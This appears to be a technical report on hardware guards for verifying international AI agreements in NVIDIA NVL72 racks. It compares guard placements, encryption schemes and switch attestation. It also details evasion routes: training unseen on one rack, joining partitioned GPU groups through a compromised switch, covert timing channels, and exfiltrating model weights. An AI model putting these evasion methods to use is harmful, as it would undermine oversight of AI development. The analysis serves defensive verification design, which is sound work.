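A rack needs 72 guards of this kind, one for each GPU. They can read data before the GPU encrypts it and after the GPU decrypts it, so they work equally well with hop-by-hop and end-to-end encryption.

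Petrie and Aarne consider the chip itself the most secure position for a guard processor, because an attacker would find it hard to alter signals that never leave the chip. If the guard is part of the chip's own design, nobody can divert chips from the factory before a guard has been added. However, only the manufacturer can add such a guard, and existing GPUs cannot benefit.

NVIDIA could perhaps achieve part of this with a firmware update. Its GPUs reportedly contain 10 to 40 small processors for management and security, some of which can access everything in the GPU, including the memory controllers. But only NVIDIA can sign firmware for them, and outside auditors would have trouble confirming how closed hardware behaves. Rival states might not accept a guard that a company from one side had built and could change.

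The guard does not have to process all 19.2 TB/s of a Rubin GPU's memory traffic. Petrie and Aarne suggest that it should be able to repeat the work of one of a Blackwell GPU's 192 main processing units, about 0.5% of the chip. The developer would declare each operation, and the guard would recompute a random part of the result and compare it with the GPU's output. These checks could expose a GPU that ran something other than the declared program. They could also expose software on two GPUs that encrypts data before handing it to NVLink. That trick defeats a guard that only reads traffic, because the guard would decrypt the packet and find more ciphertext.

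Designers could also put guards in the memory. Tom's Hardware reports eight memory stacks in each Rubin package, so a rack would need 576 guards, each next to 2.4 TB/s of traffic. Today's memory stacks can do little or no programmable computing, though the major manufacturers are trying to add it.

A guard that monitored the GPU's instructions could be much slower. In the 2024 memo's version of the interlock, programs have to pass through the guard before the GPU can load them. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that a GPU runs ten of these small programs, called kernels, per second, and that a kilobyte is enough to describe each one. The estimate is probably low for serving language models, where generating one token can take hundreds of kernels. Even a thousand times as many kernels per second would require only 10 MB/s. This guard could check the instructions sent to the GPU, but it couldn't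 verify that the GPU followed them.

Guards inside the chips still have to identify what is at the other end of a connection. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) warns that malicious chips could exchange data without logging it, and that a malicious CPU could send unlogged instructions to a compliant AI chip. A guard in GPU A can detect that data are leaving, but it needs the recipient's key or attestation report to verify that they are going to another guarded GPU.

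### Inline on the NVLink connections

If one guard handles all of a GPU's links, the rack again needs 72 guards. With a separate guard for each link, a Blackwell rack would need 1,296, because each GPU has 18 links. *Vera Rubin NVL72* (2026) lists 36 links per Rubin GPU, so a Rubin rack would need 2,592. Each GPU sends 900 GB/s in the Blackwell rack and 1,500 GB/s in the Rubin rack, and receives data at the same rate.

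A guard between the GPU's memory and its encryption circuits can read everything the GPU sends over NVLink, but a guard on the cable outside gets only ciphertext under both schemes. With hop-by-hop encryption, the designer can give the outside guard access by making it an extra hop, with one key for the GPU and another for the switch. With end-to-end encryption, the guard has to get the session key or take over the encryption from the GPU. In its essay on hardware verification, the US think tank IFP proposes a guard that would encrypt and authenticate the data coming from the AI chip.

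A guard that takes over the encryption could sit between an accelerator and its NVLink interface. NVIDIA's *Building Custom AI Infrastructure with NVLink Fusion* (2025) describes how other companies can connect their own accelerators to the rack through a chiplet, a small separate chip that contains all of the NVLink functions. An open standard called UCIe connects the chiplet to the accelerator's main chip. A guard on this connection would handle reads and writes without having to understand NVLink's proprietary protocol. Whether it could read their contents would depend on where encryption took place, which NVIDIA does not specify. In NVIDIA's own GPUs, only NVIDIA could insert a guard at the equivalent point.

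The guard does not have to carry the traffic. Petrie and Aarne would ideally let it access a buffer on the data path and control the encryption circuits, while leaving the fast data handling to the accelerator's designers. In an easier version, the guard only reads the buffer. The guard can stay small enough to audit in either version.

#### Counting computation across GPUs

Guards on the data path could also count how much computation contributed to a model. In Petrie and Aarne's scheme, each guard keeps a log with an entry for its own accelerator and one for every other accelerator whose data might have influenced its results. The guard sends this log with outgoing data, and the receiving guard adds any new entries to its own log. Where both logs list the same source, it keeps the higher figure.

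Separate entries prevent double counting. Suppose one accelerator performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to another, which performs 1,000 more and sends it back. With a single running total, the first accelerator would add the incoming 3,000 to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. With separate entries, it gets the correct total of 3,000.

For an NVL72, the log would have 72 entries of 28 bytes, or about 2 kilobytes. This is much smaller than a gradient but too large to attach to every NVLink packet. The guards could instead exchange logs every millisecond. Each guard would then send a total of 143 MB/s to the other 71, about 0.01% of a Rubin GPU's outgoing bandwidth. The guards would have to add a margin for operations performed since the last exchange. Petrie and Aarne already include such a margin for data that an accelerator sends while it is still computing.

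The weak point of this scheme is the first number in each log. The guard must get its own accelerator's count from performance counters, the code that ran or power consumption. If a developer can falsify the count, the guards will pass the false figure around the rack.

#### Two guards in series

States that distrust each other might each insist on their own guard. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, suggest passing everything through two guards, one from each bloc, and locking the device if their outputs differ. The rack would then need 144 guards instead of 72. They think raising overhead from, for example, 5% to 10% might be tolerable. Both sides would still have to trust the part that compares the outputs, or surround it with nested enclosures from different blocs.

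If the guards did the encryption, their outputs could match only if they used the same key and nonce, so each bloc's guard would know the key that protects the developer's data. Comparing the guards' decisions on whether to allow a transfer would avoid this.

### Off the data path, in control of the keys

A guard that only creates and distributes keys handles almost no traffic. The rack could have 72 such guards, one per GPU, or 18, one per compute tray.

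One candidate is the tray's management module, which monitors the hardware and handles some security functions. Petrie and Aarne note that the NVL72's module mostly follows an open standard and plugs in, so an operator could replace it without changing the rest of the tray. The module already has access to data such as power usage, but because it sits off the main data path, an attacker could more easily feed it false readings.

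This placement gives the guard more control with end-to-end encryption than with hop-by-hop. When each pair of GPUs has its own key, the guard can allow GPU A to exchange data with GPU B but not with GPU C. With hop-by-hop encryption, GPU A shares its keys only with the switches. The guard can keep a GPU out of the rack by withholding its link keys, but once the GPU is connected, the switches' forwarding tables determine which partners it can reach. A guard could therefore enforce a simple limit on cluster size under either scheme, but it needs end-to-end keys to keep several groups of GPUs apart without trusting the switches.

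The key guard cannot read the data, but it can let someone else read it later by releasing keys. An inspector could record ciphertext at the switches and ask for the keys to selected parts. Recording everything would be impractical, because at full load a Blackwell rack's GPUs send 64.8 TB/s, or 168 exabytes in 30 days. A random sample of one packet in a million would fill a manageable 168 terabytes. Frequent key changes would help protect the developer, because a released key would expose only data sent during the seconds or minutes it was in use.

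Rival blocs could also share control more cheaply than with two inline guards. Each bloc's guard could supply half of the key material, and the encryption circuit could combine the halves:

K = K₁ ⊕ K₂

Neither guard would then know K or be able to authorise a connection alone, and the data would not have to pass through extra hardware.

A guard that controls only keys cannot stop an approved GPU from passing data to other machines. GPU A could decrypt a gradient and send it through its CPU and network card to a machine outside the declared cluster. Petrie and Aarne list a similar attack, in which someone secretly adds a bridge between two supposedly separate clusters. The network card is slower than NVLink but still carries 100 GB/s. Closing this route requires either a guard at the network card or encryption there with keys that the key guard controls. The key guard also cannot measure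 how much computing a GPU does.

### In or beside each switch

The rack needs only 18 guards if each switch chip has one, or nine if each switch tray does. Each of these guards has to handle more traffic than a guard anywhere else on the NVLink network. Each switch chip in NVIDIA's Blackwell rack has a total bandwidth of 7.2 TB/s, or 3.6 TB/s in each direction.

At 75 operations per byte, hop-by-hop encryption would require 540 trillion operations per second in each switch chip. The chip's circuits for in-switch reduction perform 3.6 trillion per second, so they could not do this work. The switch would need about 300 AES circuits of the kind described above.

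With hop-by-hop encryption, a guard in the switch can read the data, but it gets only about an eighteenth of any large transfer. To check a complete gradient, the guards would have to combine their parts, which would create another stream of sensitive data to protect. Counting bytes or looking for undeclared connections is easier because each guard can send a short summary.

With end-to-end encryption, the guard can still count the GPUs that work together. The designer could let the switch guards inspect the contents too by adding them to each GPU's list of approved recipients. The switch would still forward ciphertext, but it would also copy some packets to its guard to decrypt. If the switch copied 1% of the traffic, each guard would receive 36 GB/s, about a third of what an 800 Gb/s network card handles.

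A guard with these keys would be a new place where plaintext exists, and an attacker who broke into it could read everything that crossed its switch. The guard would also depend on the switch to choose the copies correctly. Guards at the GPUs could compensate by reporting how many packets they had sent and which ones the switch should copy.

Some data never reach an NVLink switch, so they avoid a guard placed there. NVIDIA's diagram of the Blackwell rack shows two GPUs and one Grace CPU on each board. If both GPUs can use the CPU's memory, they can exchange data through it without a switch. In the Rubin rack, the links between the CPU and its two GPUs have a combined bandwidth of 1.8 TB/s, so this route is fast, but it joins only two GPUs. Data that leave through a network card also avoid the guard.

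Someone could also replace a switch tray with one that has no guard. To prevent its use, the GPUs would need hardware that checks the switch before releasing or accepting keys. Guards in the switches therefore don't remove the need for trusted hardware at the GPUs.

### At the network card

Petrie and Aarne consider the network card the most promising place for a guard built by someone other than the GPU's manufacturer. Modern cards already contain programmable processors and encryption circuits, and Amazon uses its own cards instead of NVIDIA's in its NVL72 systems.

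A GB300 rack would need a guard for each of its 72 ConnectX cards, and one for each of its 18 BlueField cards if developers can send data through them.

According to *Vera Rubin NVL72*, the newer rack has 144 ConnectX cards. It probably has another 18 BlueField cards, for 162 in all. PCWPlus reports that NVIDIA raised the rack's official network bandwidth from 28.8 to 32.4 TB/s. That 3.6 TB/s increase is exactly what 18 more 800 Gb/s cards would add.

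The choice between hop-by-hop and end-to-end encryption on NVLink doesn't matter to this guard, since no NVLink traffic reaches it. The guard can read the data leaving the rack if the card encrypts it, but only the addresses and volumes if software has encrypted it earlier.

Petrie and Aarne partly make up for this by letting the card read GPU memory directly, but such reads give the guard only occasional samples. At 200 GB/s, the speed of two 800 Gb/s cards, a guard would need 1.4 seconds to copy a Rubin GPU's 288 GB of memory, while the GPU can move that much data to or from memory in 15 milliseconds. A sophisticated attacker might also falsify the data, which passes through several components on its way to the guard. And when Petrie and Aarne wrote, NVIDIA's confidential computing blocked direct memory access by third-party devices, so turning it on would have removed the guard's only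 view of work inside the rack.

The amount of traffic this guard misses is growing. It missed the exchanges among the eight GPUs in a Hopper server, and it misses those among all 72 in an NVL72. NVIDIA's August 2025 roadmap includes a later rack with 1.5 PB/s of NVLink bandwidth, about seven times the Vera Rubin NVL72's current bandwidth.

### What one rack could train unseen

Suppose a developer trains a model on a single Vera Rubin NVL72 for 30 days, with guards only at the network cards. NVIDIA lists 1,260 PFLOPS for training in FP8, an 8-bit number format. One PFLOPS is 10¹⁵ floating-point operations per second. If the rack achieves 40% of that speed on average, a round figure for a well-run training job, it performs:

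1,260 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 2,592,000 seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations. The rack would reach 13% of that in a month. The result depends heavily on the number format:

| Format | Peak speed of the rack | 30 days at 40% | Share of 10²⁵ | Days to reach 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
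| BF16 (16-bit) | 288 PFLOPS | 3.0 × 10²³ | 3% | 1,005 |
| FP8 (8-bit) | 1,260 PFLOPS | 1.3 × 10²⁴ | 13% | 230 |
| NVFP4 (4-bit) | 2,520 PFLOPS | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 26% | 115 |

One rack therefore cannot secretly cross the 10²⁵ threshold in a month, but in FP8 it could do so in less than eight months. To finish in 30 days, the developer would need eight racks, which would have to exchange data through the guarded network cards. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines use a lower threshold, 10²³ operations, as one sign that a model is general-purpose, and one rack would pass it within a month in any of the three formats.

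A budget of 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations is enough to train a substantial model. Training takes roughly six operations per active parameter per token. DeepSeek V3 has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token, according to Petrie and Aarne. The rack could train such a model on about 5.9 trillion tokens. At 16 bytes per parameter, the model and the data structures used to train it would take up 10.7 of the rack's 20.7 terabytes of GPU memory.

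The network cards might carry no data during the run. At four bytes per token, the training text would take up about 24 terabytes, and the rack has up to 54 terabytes of CPU memory, according to NVIDIA. The developer could load the text in advance, train for a month without using the network, and then send out the finished model.

A guard could even undercount the model's computation when the model left. If each network card's guard counted only its own GPU's operations, it would record 1.8 × 10²² operations, which is one seventy-second of the true amount and below even the Commission's lower figure.

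The remedy is to treat the rack as one very large accelerator, so that the guards would attribute all 72 GPUs' operations to any data leaving through any card. This would overcount if the GPUs were running unrelated jobs, but the developer could not use NVLink to hide computation. The guards could avoid relying on GPU counters by assuming that the rack always runs at its peak, in which case its count would reach 10²⁵ operations after 46 days in NVFP4. A developer who cleared the rack's memory more often than that could show that no model trained there from scratch had crossed the threshold. If the developer later reloaded an unfinished model, it would have to re-enter through a guarded card, where the guards could add its earlier computation to the count.

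All of this requires an enclosure around the whole rack, since a developer could otherwise connect an unguarded network card or storage device. Repairs make the enclosure awkward. Petrie and Aarne cite Meta's report of 466 interruptions in 54 days while it trained Llama 3 on 16,000 H100s. At that rate, 72 GPUs would have one interruption about every 26 days. Meta traced most of the unexpected interruptions to hardware, although many hardware faults can be fixed without opening the rack. The NVL72's layout helps because its GPUs all connect to central switches, so it can continue without a failed GPU more easily than a rack whose chips pass data from neighbour to neighbour.

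### Matching the guard to the rule

The best placement depends on what a rule restricts. If it limits which GPUs can work together, guards that control end-to-end keys are probably the best choice, because they handle little data and leave the switches outside the trust boundary. These guards need encryption circuits that accept only their keys, and only the GPU's manufacturer can provide those circuits.

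Enforcing limits on training compute requires either evidence from the GPUs themselves or the cautious assumption that a sealed rack always runs at full speed. Enforcing rules about what a model contains or how a developer trains it requires access to plaintext, and a guard on the GPU's die or package is the strongest option. Guards at the network cards are the most realistic choice for existing racks, if inspectors are willing to treat each rack as a single unit. Guards at the switches are most useful as an independent check on how many GPUs communicate.

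The bandwidth figures below are for one direction in a Blackwell rack, and the network-card figures are for the GB300 version.

| Placement | Guards per rack | Bandwidth per guard | Visible with hop-by-hop encryption | Visible with end-to-end encryption | What escapes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the GPU die or package | 72 | Samples of memory traffic | Plaintext in the GPU | Plaintext in the GPU | Work on unguarded chips, and data sent to them unless the guard checks the recipient |
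| Inline on NVLink | 72, or 1,296 with one per link | 900 GB/s, or 50 GB/s per link | Plaintext, if the guard is inside the encryption or is a hop itself | Plaintext, if the guard is inside the encryption or has the keys | Data sent through the CPU or network card, and data that software has scrambled |
| Off the data path, controlling keys | 72, or 18 with one per tray | A few kilobytes per key change | Which GPUs may connect to the switches | Which GPUs may exchange data with each other | Contents, amount of computation, and data that an approved GPU passes on |
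| In or beside each switch | 18, or 9 with one per tray | 3.6 TB/s, or 7.2 TB/s per tray | About an eighteenth of the plaintext at each chip | Sender, receiver, size and timing, plus contents if the guard has the keys | Work inside a GPU, and data sent through the CPU or network card |
| At the network card | 72, plus 18 for storage and management | 100 GB/s | Only traffic that leaves the rack | Only traffic that leaves the rack | All NVLink traffic, including a complete training run on one rack |

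## What a compromised switch can do and what limits it

Most of these guard placements leave the NVLink switches under someone else's control. A switch is compromised when it handles traffic in ways the rules forbid, whether because an attacker changed its firmware or because an administrator gave it forbidden settings. A compromised switch could harm a developer by leaking or corrupting data, or help a developer evade the rules by connecting GPUs that the guards should keep apart.

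### What controls a switch

Each switch chip runs its own firmware. The switch tray holds two of these chips and a separate CPU, which runs NVOS, NVIDIA's Linux-based operating system. Management software running on NVOS controls which GPUs can reach each other.

The central program in this software is NMX-Controller. Every switch tray comes with a copy, but NVIDIA allows only one tray in the rack to run it. The running copy configures all the switches, including the forwarding tables of all 18 chips. Anyone who controls it can redirect traffic throughout the rack without changing any chip's firmware.

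NMX-Controller also divides the rack into partitions. NVIDIA's *NVLink Partition Management* shows how an administrator splits 72 GPUs into two partitions of 36 with commands on the lead switch. A GPU belongs to only one partition at a time and cannot connect over NVLink to GPUs in another. According to NVIDIA's *Networking NMX Controller (NMX-C) Documentation*, a rack normally starts with one default partition in which all the GPUs can communicate. If an administrator turns off the default partition, the switches route nothing until someone creates a partition. That setting is safer for a governed rack, but anyone who can edit the configuration can reverse it.

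Programs outside the rack can also create partitions, delete them or add GPUs to them over a network connection. NVIDIA supplies a central manager for several racks, and further software that uses it to set up partitions for a cloud provider's tenants. Someone could take control of the switches from any of these systems.

A developer who administers the rack would not need to break into anything to change its partitions, which NVIDIA describes as a way to separate tenants from each other. NMX-Controller notifies other connected programs when a partition changes, and a guard could subscribe to these notices. They would reveal a mistake, but a hostile administrator might be able to run an altered version of NMX-Controller that doesn't send them.

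Yin and Wang tested partitions on an eight-GPU B300 server. Two confidential tenants ran at the same time, and each saw only its own two GPUs. Partitions therefore work when the host sets them up correctly. But the tenants' attestation evidence did not cover the routing tables, so the tenants had no proof that the switches would keep sending their traffic to the right place.

### Plaintext, hop-by-hop and end-to-end links

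Suppose GPUs A and B form one group, GPUs C and D form another, and a rule forbids the groups from exchanging data. Each GPU has a guard that checks incoming packets and, if the links use encryption, controls the keys. The table shows what a compromised switch could do.

| Can the switch... | Plaintext links | Hop-by-hop encryption | End-to-end encryption |
|---|---|---|---|
| read data? | Yes | Yes | No, but it can see sender, receiver, size and timing |
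| alter data unnoticed? | Yes | Yes | No, if packets carry authentication tags |
| misdirect data? | Yes, and the wrong GPU can read them | Yes, and the wrong GPU can read them | Yes, but a GPU without the key cannot read them |
| block data? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| join the two groups? | Yes | Yes, unless the guards also verify the original sender | No, if the groups have separate keys and GPUs reject packets without a valid tag |

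With plaintext links, GPU C can identify a packet's sender only from the header, which the switch can rewrite. Anyone who can insert a device into a cable can also rewrite it, so securing the switch would not be enough.

Hop-by-hop encryption protects the cables but gives a compromised switch almost the same powers as plaintext does.

End-to-end encryption limits a compromised switch only if every GPU requires it. If GPU C also accepted unencrypted packets, the software on GPU A could turn encryption off and let the switch deliver its data, so the receiving circuits must reject any packet without a valid tag. Encryption also doesn't separate groups of GPUs if the whole rack shares one group key. GPU C can then decrypt GPU A's packets, and only the partitions keep the groups apart, so a compromised switch could connect the groups.

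#### Blocked traffic

Encryption cannot force a switch to deliver a packet. A single faulty switch chip may affect the whole rack because every GPU has a link to it. NVIDIA warned in its October 2025 guide that if any of a GPU's links is inactive, the driver cannot interact with other GPUs. But NVIDIA also lists a state in which a GPU keeps working with less bandwidth, so the damage probably depends on software version and settings.

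The guards may have to use the same switches for their own messages, such as key exchanges, licence renewals and alarms. Their designer must then decide what a guard does when these messages stop arriving. If it lets the GPU carry on, a developer can escape a rule by blocking the message that enforces it, but if it stops the GPU, a saboteur with access to one switch could halt the rack. The second risk is easier to accept in a governed rack, since the operator has a strong reason to repair a switch that is reducing its computing time. A short grace period and a second route over Ethernet would reduce false alarms, which Petrie and Aarne want to be rare.

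### Does the switch become an unguarded path?

A compromised switch is an unguarded path if GPU A can use it to send data to GPU C without either guard detecting it. Whether GPU A can do this depends on what GPU C's guard can verify about an incoming packet.

Under hop-by-hop encryption, GPU A's guard allows a packet addressed to GPU B, an approved partner. A compromised switch can then decrypt the packet, change the header so that GPU D appears to be the sender, and encrypt it again for GPU C. GPU C's guard finds a correct tag and an approved sender. Even if the guard can read the contents, that is little help, because a gradient from GPU A looks much like one from GPU D. The tag proves only that the packet came from the switch, so a guard that can verify only the last hop will let the data through.

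The guards could still discover the exchange by comparing records. If each guard counts the data its GPU sends to and receives from every partner, GPU C's count of data received from GPU D will exceed GPU D's count of data sent to GPU C. A careful attacker could make the totals match by dropping some of GPU D's real packets, so the guards would have to compare digests of the data as well as amounts. They would also have to sign the records with keys the switch does not have. This method exposes a violation only after it has happened, which is enough for verification but not for enforcement.

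When each pair of GPUs has its own key for end-to-end encryption, a compromised switch can still deliver GPU A's packet to GPU C, but GPU C discards it because it lacks the key. The switch cannot disguise the packet as GPU D's either, because it would need GPU D's key to compute the authentication tag. A compromised switch is therefore an unguarded path when links are in plaintext or use ordinary hop-by-hop encryption, but end-to-end encryption under the guards' control mostly closes that path.

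A compromised switch could still leak information between GPUs that are not approved to communicate if software on the GPUs cooperates with it. GPU A could vary the size or timing of packets to its approved partners, and the switch could pass the pattern on to GPU C, which is not one of them, by delaying packets to it. Such a channel would probably carry far less data than the link itself. Its capacity over NVLink is unknown, so a designer who wanted strict separation would have to measure it.

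### How much one switch chip can carry

If the GPUs in a Blackwell rack spread their traffic evenly, one switch chip carries only 1/18 (5.6%) of each GPU's traffic. But the chip is linked to all 72 GPUs, so its total bandwidth is 7.2 TB/s.

In smaller systems, each switch chip carries a larger share of the traffic, but for fewer GPUs. Yin and Wang count two switch chips in an eight-GPU B300 server and four in a Hopper server, so one chip would carry half of the traffic in the B300 server and a quarter in the Hopper server.

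The 1/18 figure applies to an attacker who has changed one chip's firmware, but an attacker who controls NMX-Controller can change the routes on all 18 chips.

#### Joint training through one chip

Suppose a rule splits the rack into two groups of 36 GPUs. Seventeen switch chips keep the groups apart, but one compromised chip connects them over plaintext or hop-by-hop encrypted links. That chip can carry 36 × 50 GB/s = 1.8 TB/s from each group to the other.

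Each GPU's share of this connection is 50 GB/s, or 400 Gb/s, half the 800 Gb/s of the network card that connects a GPU in a GB300 rack to GPUs in other racks. Developers use such cards to link GPUs in large training clusters.

How well the groups could train together depends on how the developer divides the work. In the simplest arrangement, each group has its own copy of the model and trains it on different examples. The GPUs in each group first add up their gradients through the switches as usual. Then only the two totals have to cross the compromised chip. For a model with 100 billion parameters and two bytes per gradient value, each total is 200 GB. Each GPU sends 1/36 of its group's total, or 5.6 GB, which takes 0.11 seconds.

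The computing takes much longer than the exchange. At six operations per parameter per token, a step on four million tokens takes 2.4 × 10¹⁸ operations. If a Blackwell GPU can perform 5 × 10¹⁵ 8-bit operations per second, a figure inferred from Rubin's speed, and achieves 40% of that rate, the 72 GPUs need 16.7 seconds for the step. The exchange adds less than 1% to that time.

The table applies the same assumptions to other models and arrangements. The trillion-parameter model has 100 layers and passes 16,384 two-byte numbers per token from one layer to the next. Mixture-of-experts models are harder for the developer because they have many parameters to exchange but do little computing per token.

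| Arrangement | Model | Data each way, per step | Transfer time | Computing time | Time added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A copy in each group | 100 billion parameters, all active | 200 GB | 0.11 s | 16.7 s | 0.7% |
| A copy in each group | 400 billion parameters, 20 billion active | 800 GB | 0.44 s | 3.3 s | 13% |
| First layers in one group, last layers in the other | 1 trillion parameters, 50 billion active | 131 GB | 0.15 s | 8.3 s | 1.7% |
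| Every layer split across both groups | 1 trillion parameters, 50 billion active | 52 TB | 29 s | 8.3 s | 350% |

These are rough estimates. They assume that the GPUs wait during each transfer, which overstates the slowdown transfers cause, and they leave out the idle time when one group waits for the other's layers. The last row assumes two all-reduces per layer in the forward pass and two in the backward pass.

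One chip is therefore enough for unauthorised joint training if the developer doesn't split individual layers across the groups. Dividing the model by layers would also defeat the purpose of many cluster limits. At 16 bytes per parameter, a trillion-parameter model needs 16 TB during training. Two groups of 288 GB GPUs, with 20.7 TB between them, could hold it together but not separately.

An even smaller leak would be useful to the developer. In the example with 100 billion parameters, joining the groups saves 16.7 of the 33.3 seconds that one group alone would need to compute each step, so the developer gains whenever the exchange takes less than 16.7 seconds. The break-even bandwidth is 12 GB/s, less than 1% of what the compromised chip can carry between the groups. A guard that watched only for large changes in traffic would miss a leak that small.

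#### Reading through one chip

An attacker who wants to steal a model might seem to get only an eighteenth of it from one chip. That is true if the GPUs always send the same part of a message through the same chip. NVIDIA has not published how they divide messages. If the division is random, the chip sees a different eighteenth each time the GPUs send the same data, and after *n* transfers it has seen:

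1 − (17/18)ⁿ

A compromised switch would have half the data after 13 transfers and 95% after 53. In some training arrangements, the GPUs send each other the parameters at every step. The parameters change a little between steps, so the stolen copy would mix slightly different versions, but much of it would probably still be useful.

The attacker also has to get the data out of the switch. NVIDIA's *Network Logical Architecture* lists switches with 1 Gb/s ports for the network that manages GB300 racks. If the switch tray's management connection runs at this speed, it is much slower than NVLink, but the attacker could still send out a terabyte in 2.2 hours. An operator should therefore limit and monitor what switch trays send over the management network. End-to-end encryption would make the copied data unreadable to the attacker.

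### Verifying the original sender

Verifying the original sender is the most direct way to address altered data, misdirected data and the path between groups. End-to-end encryption allows this verification if every packet has a tag. Petrie and Aarne make confidential and authenticated communication between guards a basic requirement, partly because eavesdropping on the network could otherwise be used to get around rules about how developers share data.

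A designer who wants the switch to read traffic, for example because the switch contains a guard, could keep hop-by-hop encryption and add a second authentication tag, computed with a key that only the two GPUs have. The switch could then read a packet but could not change it or pass it off as another GPU's without being detected. A 16-byte tag for every 256 bytes of data would use about 6% more bandwidth. One tag for every 4,096 bytes would use only 0.4% more, but the receiver would have to wait for all 4,096 bytes before it could check any of them.

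This scheme cannot cover in-switch reduction, because the switch computes the total. Sender verification also identifies only the GPU that sent a packet, so data from a machine outside the group will have a correct tag if an approved GPU passes it on.

### Attesting the switch

Attestation addresses a separate risk, that a switch may be running altered software. The developer and the inspector need evidence about the switch when links are plaintext or encrypted hop by hop, because secrecy and separation then both depend on it. With end-to-end encryption, attestation mainly helps to explain a failure.

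NVIDIA describes six signed reports for a switch tray of the GB200 rack. Two cover the switch chips' firmware. The others cover the management controller's firmware, the configuration of a programmable chip, the CPU's start-up firmware, and the settings and boot loader that start NVOS. A rack with nine trays would produce 54 reports. An inspector has to check all 18 switch chips, because one compromised chip is enough to connect the groups. Checking nine at random would leave a 50% chance of missing a single compromised chip.

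The management controller collects most of these reports and passes them to the inspector. It can withhold a report, but it cannot forge another component's signature without that component's key. The inspector should send a new random number with each request. NVIDIA makes this optional in the tray's own command-line tool, and if the inspector omits the number, the management controller chooses it. The inspector then has weaker evidence that the report is new, because the management controller is under the developer's control.

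#### Routes and partitions

NVIDIA's list does not include the forwarding tables, the partitions or NMX-Controller. NVIDIA wrote in the previous version of the document that the report on the tray's CPU covered its core start-up firmware, drivers and security configuration. A switch with genuine firmware will still follow a table that connects two groups meant to be kept apart, and all six reports from its tray will look correct.

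For eight-GPU servers, Yin and Wang suggest signing the routing tables and running the management software in a virtual machine that can attest itself. In an NVL72, the equivalent would be a report that covers NMX-Controller and the routes it has set. An administrator can change routes at any time, so the inspector would need a new report after each change, or a signed log that nobody can edit. If the guards control end-to-end keys, a wrong route is much less serious, because it cannot give GPU C the key to GPU A's traffic.

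#### Swapped reports

Even a complete report may come from the wrong switch, because a compromised switch could pass the inspector's challenge to a genuine one elsewhere and return the genuine switch's answer. Nertney and Gilson (2026) name such relay and substitution attacks among the problems the industry still has to solve, in the summary of a June 2026 talk about attesting the Vera Rubin rack's GPUs, CPUs and NVLink switches as one system.

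Hop-by-hop encryption partly addresses this problem. If the GPU and the switch establish their link key in the same exchange as the attestation, the GPU can verify that the device at the other end of the link is the one that signed the report. Plaintext links have no key to tie the report to, so an inspector would have to rely on the wiring and seals.

#### Reliance on NVIDIA

NVIDIA's certificate authority certifies the keys that sign these reports. NVIDIA's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*, which also covers the switch chip for sixth-generation NVLink, explains that NVIDIA supplies the list of correct measurements too. The inspector therefore depends on NVIDIA alone to establish that a switch is genuine and that its firmware is approved.

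A cloud customer has already accepted having to trust NVIDIA by buying time on its hardware, but a state that distrusts the United States might not accept this. Anyone who stole NVIDIA's signing keys, or had the legal power to compel their use, could make a malicious switch look genuine. Requiring a second signature from an independent reviewer would help if the reviewer could compile the firmware from source code and obtain the same digest, but it would not reveal a backdoor in the chip's circuits.

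Physical access is another weakness. Researchers have recently shown that people who can tamper with the hardware can defeat the attestation of some widely used confidential-computing systems.

### Building the switch as a guarded node

A switch that adds gradients has to decrypt them, so it needs its own protection. A designer could make it a guarded node, with a guard processor controlling its keys. The guard would verify each GPU before accepting its data and refuse to add inputs from different groups.

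The switch could also sign a list of the GPUs that contributed to each total. At one bit per GPU, the list for a 72-GPU rack takes nine bytes. A guard at a receiving GPU could check the list against the GPUs that its own GPU is allowed to work with. This restores some of the information about original senders that in-switch reduction removes, but the receiver would still have to trust that the switch's list is accurate.

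The main drawback is that 18 more devices in the rack must resist a determined attacker. A breach of any one of them exposes the traffic it decrypts for all 72 GPUs. Most of the switch would remain a closed NVIDIA design, so auditors could inspect the guard but still not know whether the circuits around it bypass it. Only NVIDIA could build such a switch, and existing racks would need new trays to use it. The designer can limit the damage by letting the switch decrypt only all-reduce traffic, or avoid the problem by doing the arithmetic on the GPUs.

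### Enclosing the tray or the rack

A secure enclosure protects against people who replace a tray, alter a chip or attach equipment to a cable, but not against an administrator who changes the partitions over the network. The NVIDIA switch tray has one Ethernet port for its management controller and two for its CPU, and the operator needs them to run the rack. An enclosure would therefore also need a guard or filter on these connections that lets only authorised commands through.

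The encryption determines how much the enclosure has to cover. With plaintext links, the data are exposed on all 1,296 connections between the GPUs and the switches, so the enclosure has to surround the rack. With hop-by-hop encryption, the cables can stay outside the enclosure, and sealing the nine switch trays would be enough on the switch side. With end-to-end encryption, the switch trays don't have to be sealed to protect the data or keep the groups apart. The GPUs and their guards need protection in every case because they handle plaintext and keys.

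The response to tampering can be milder for a switch than for a GPU, whose enclosure may have to disable the chip permanently. Disabling 72 GPUs because of a faulty sensor would be very expensive. A sealed switch tray could instead erase its link keys when opened. If the links use hop-by-hop encryption, the GPUs would then reject the tray, and the rack would lose a ninth of its NVLink bandwidth until the operator replaced it. Plaintext links have no keys to erase, so the GPUs would need another way to reject an opened tray.

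#### Repairs

An enclosure has to allow for ordinary maintenance. Meta's failure rate for Llama 3 works out to one interruption per rack every 26 days. At that rate, a data centre with 100 sealed racks would have nearly four interruptions a day. Not all of these would require opening a rack, because operators can fix many faults remotely, but inspectors probably could not attend every repair in person.

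Sealed trays make repairs easier. An operator could keep spare trays that inspectors had already sealed, and swap one in for a faulty tray without exposing the rest of the rack. NVIDIA says its sixth-generation NVLink switch supports hot-swapping and can run in a partially populated rack, so the Rubin generation may suit this approach better than Blackwell. The guards would have to authenticate the replacement tray before giving it any keys, because a repair would otherwise be the easiest opportunity to install a compromised switch.

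A sealed rack also needs an emergency procedure. The NVL72 is liquid-cooled, and NVIDIA's recommended rack-management software includes leak detection. If coolant leaks onto the electronics, the operator cannot wait for an inspector. The rules would have to let staff open the rack at once, and the guards would then lock the GPUs until an inspector had examined and resealed the rack.
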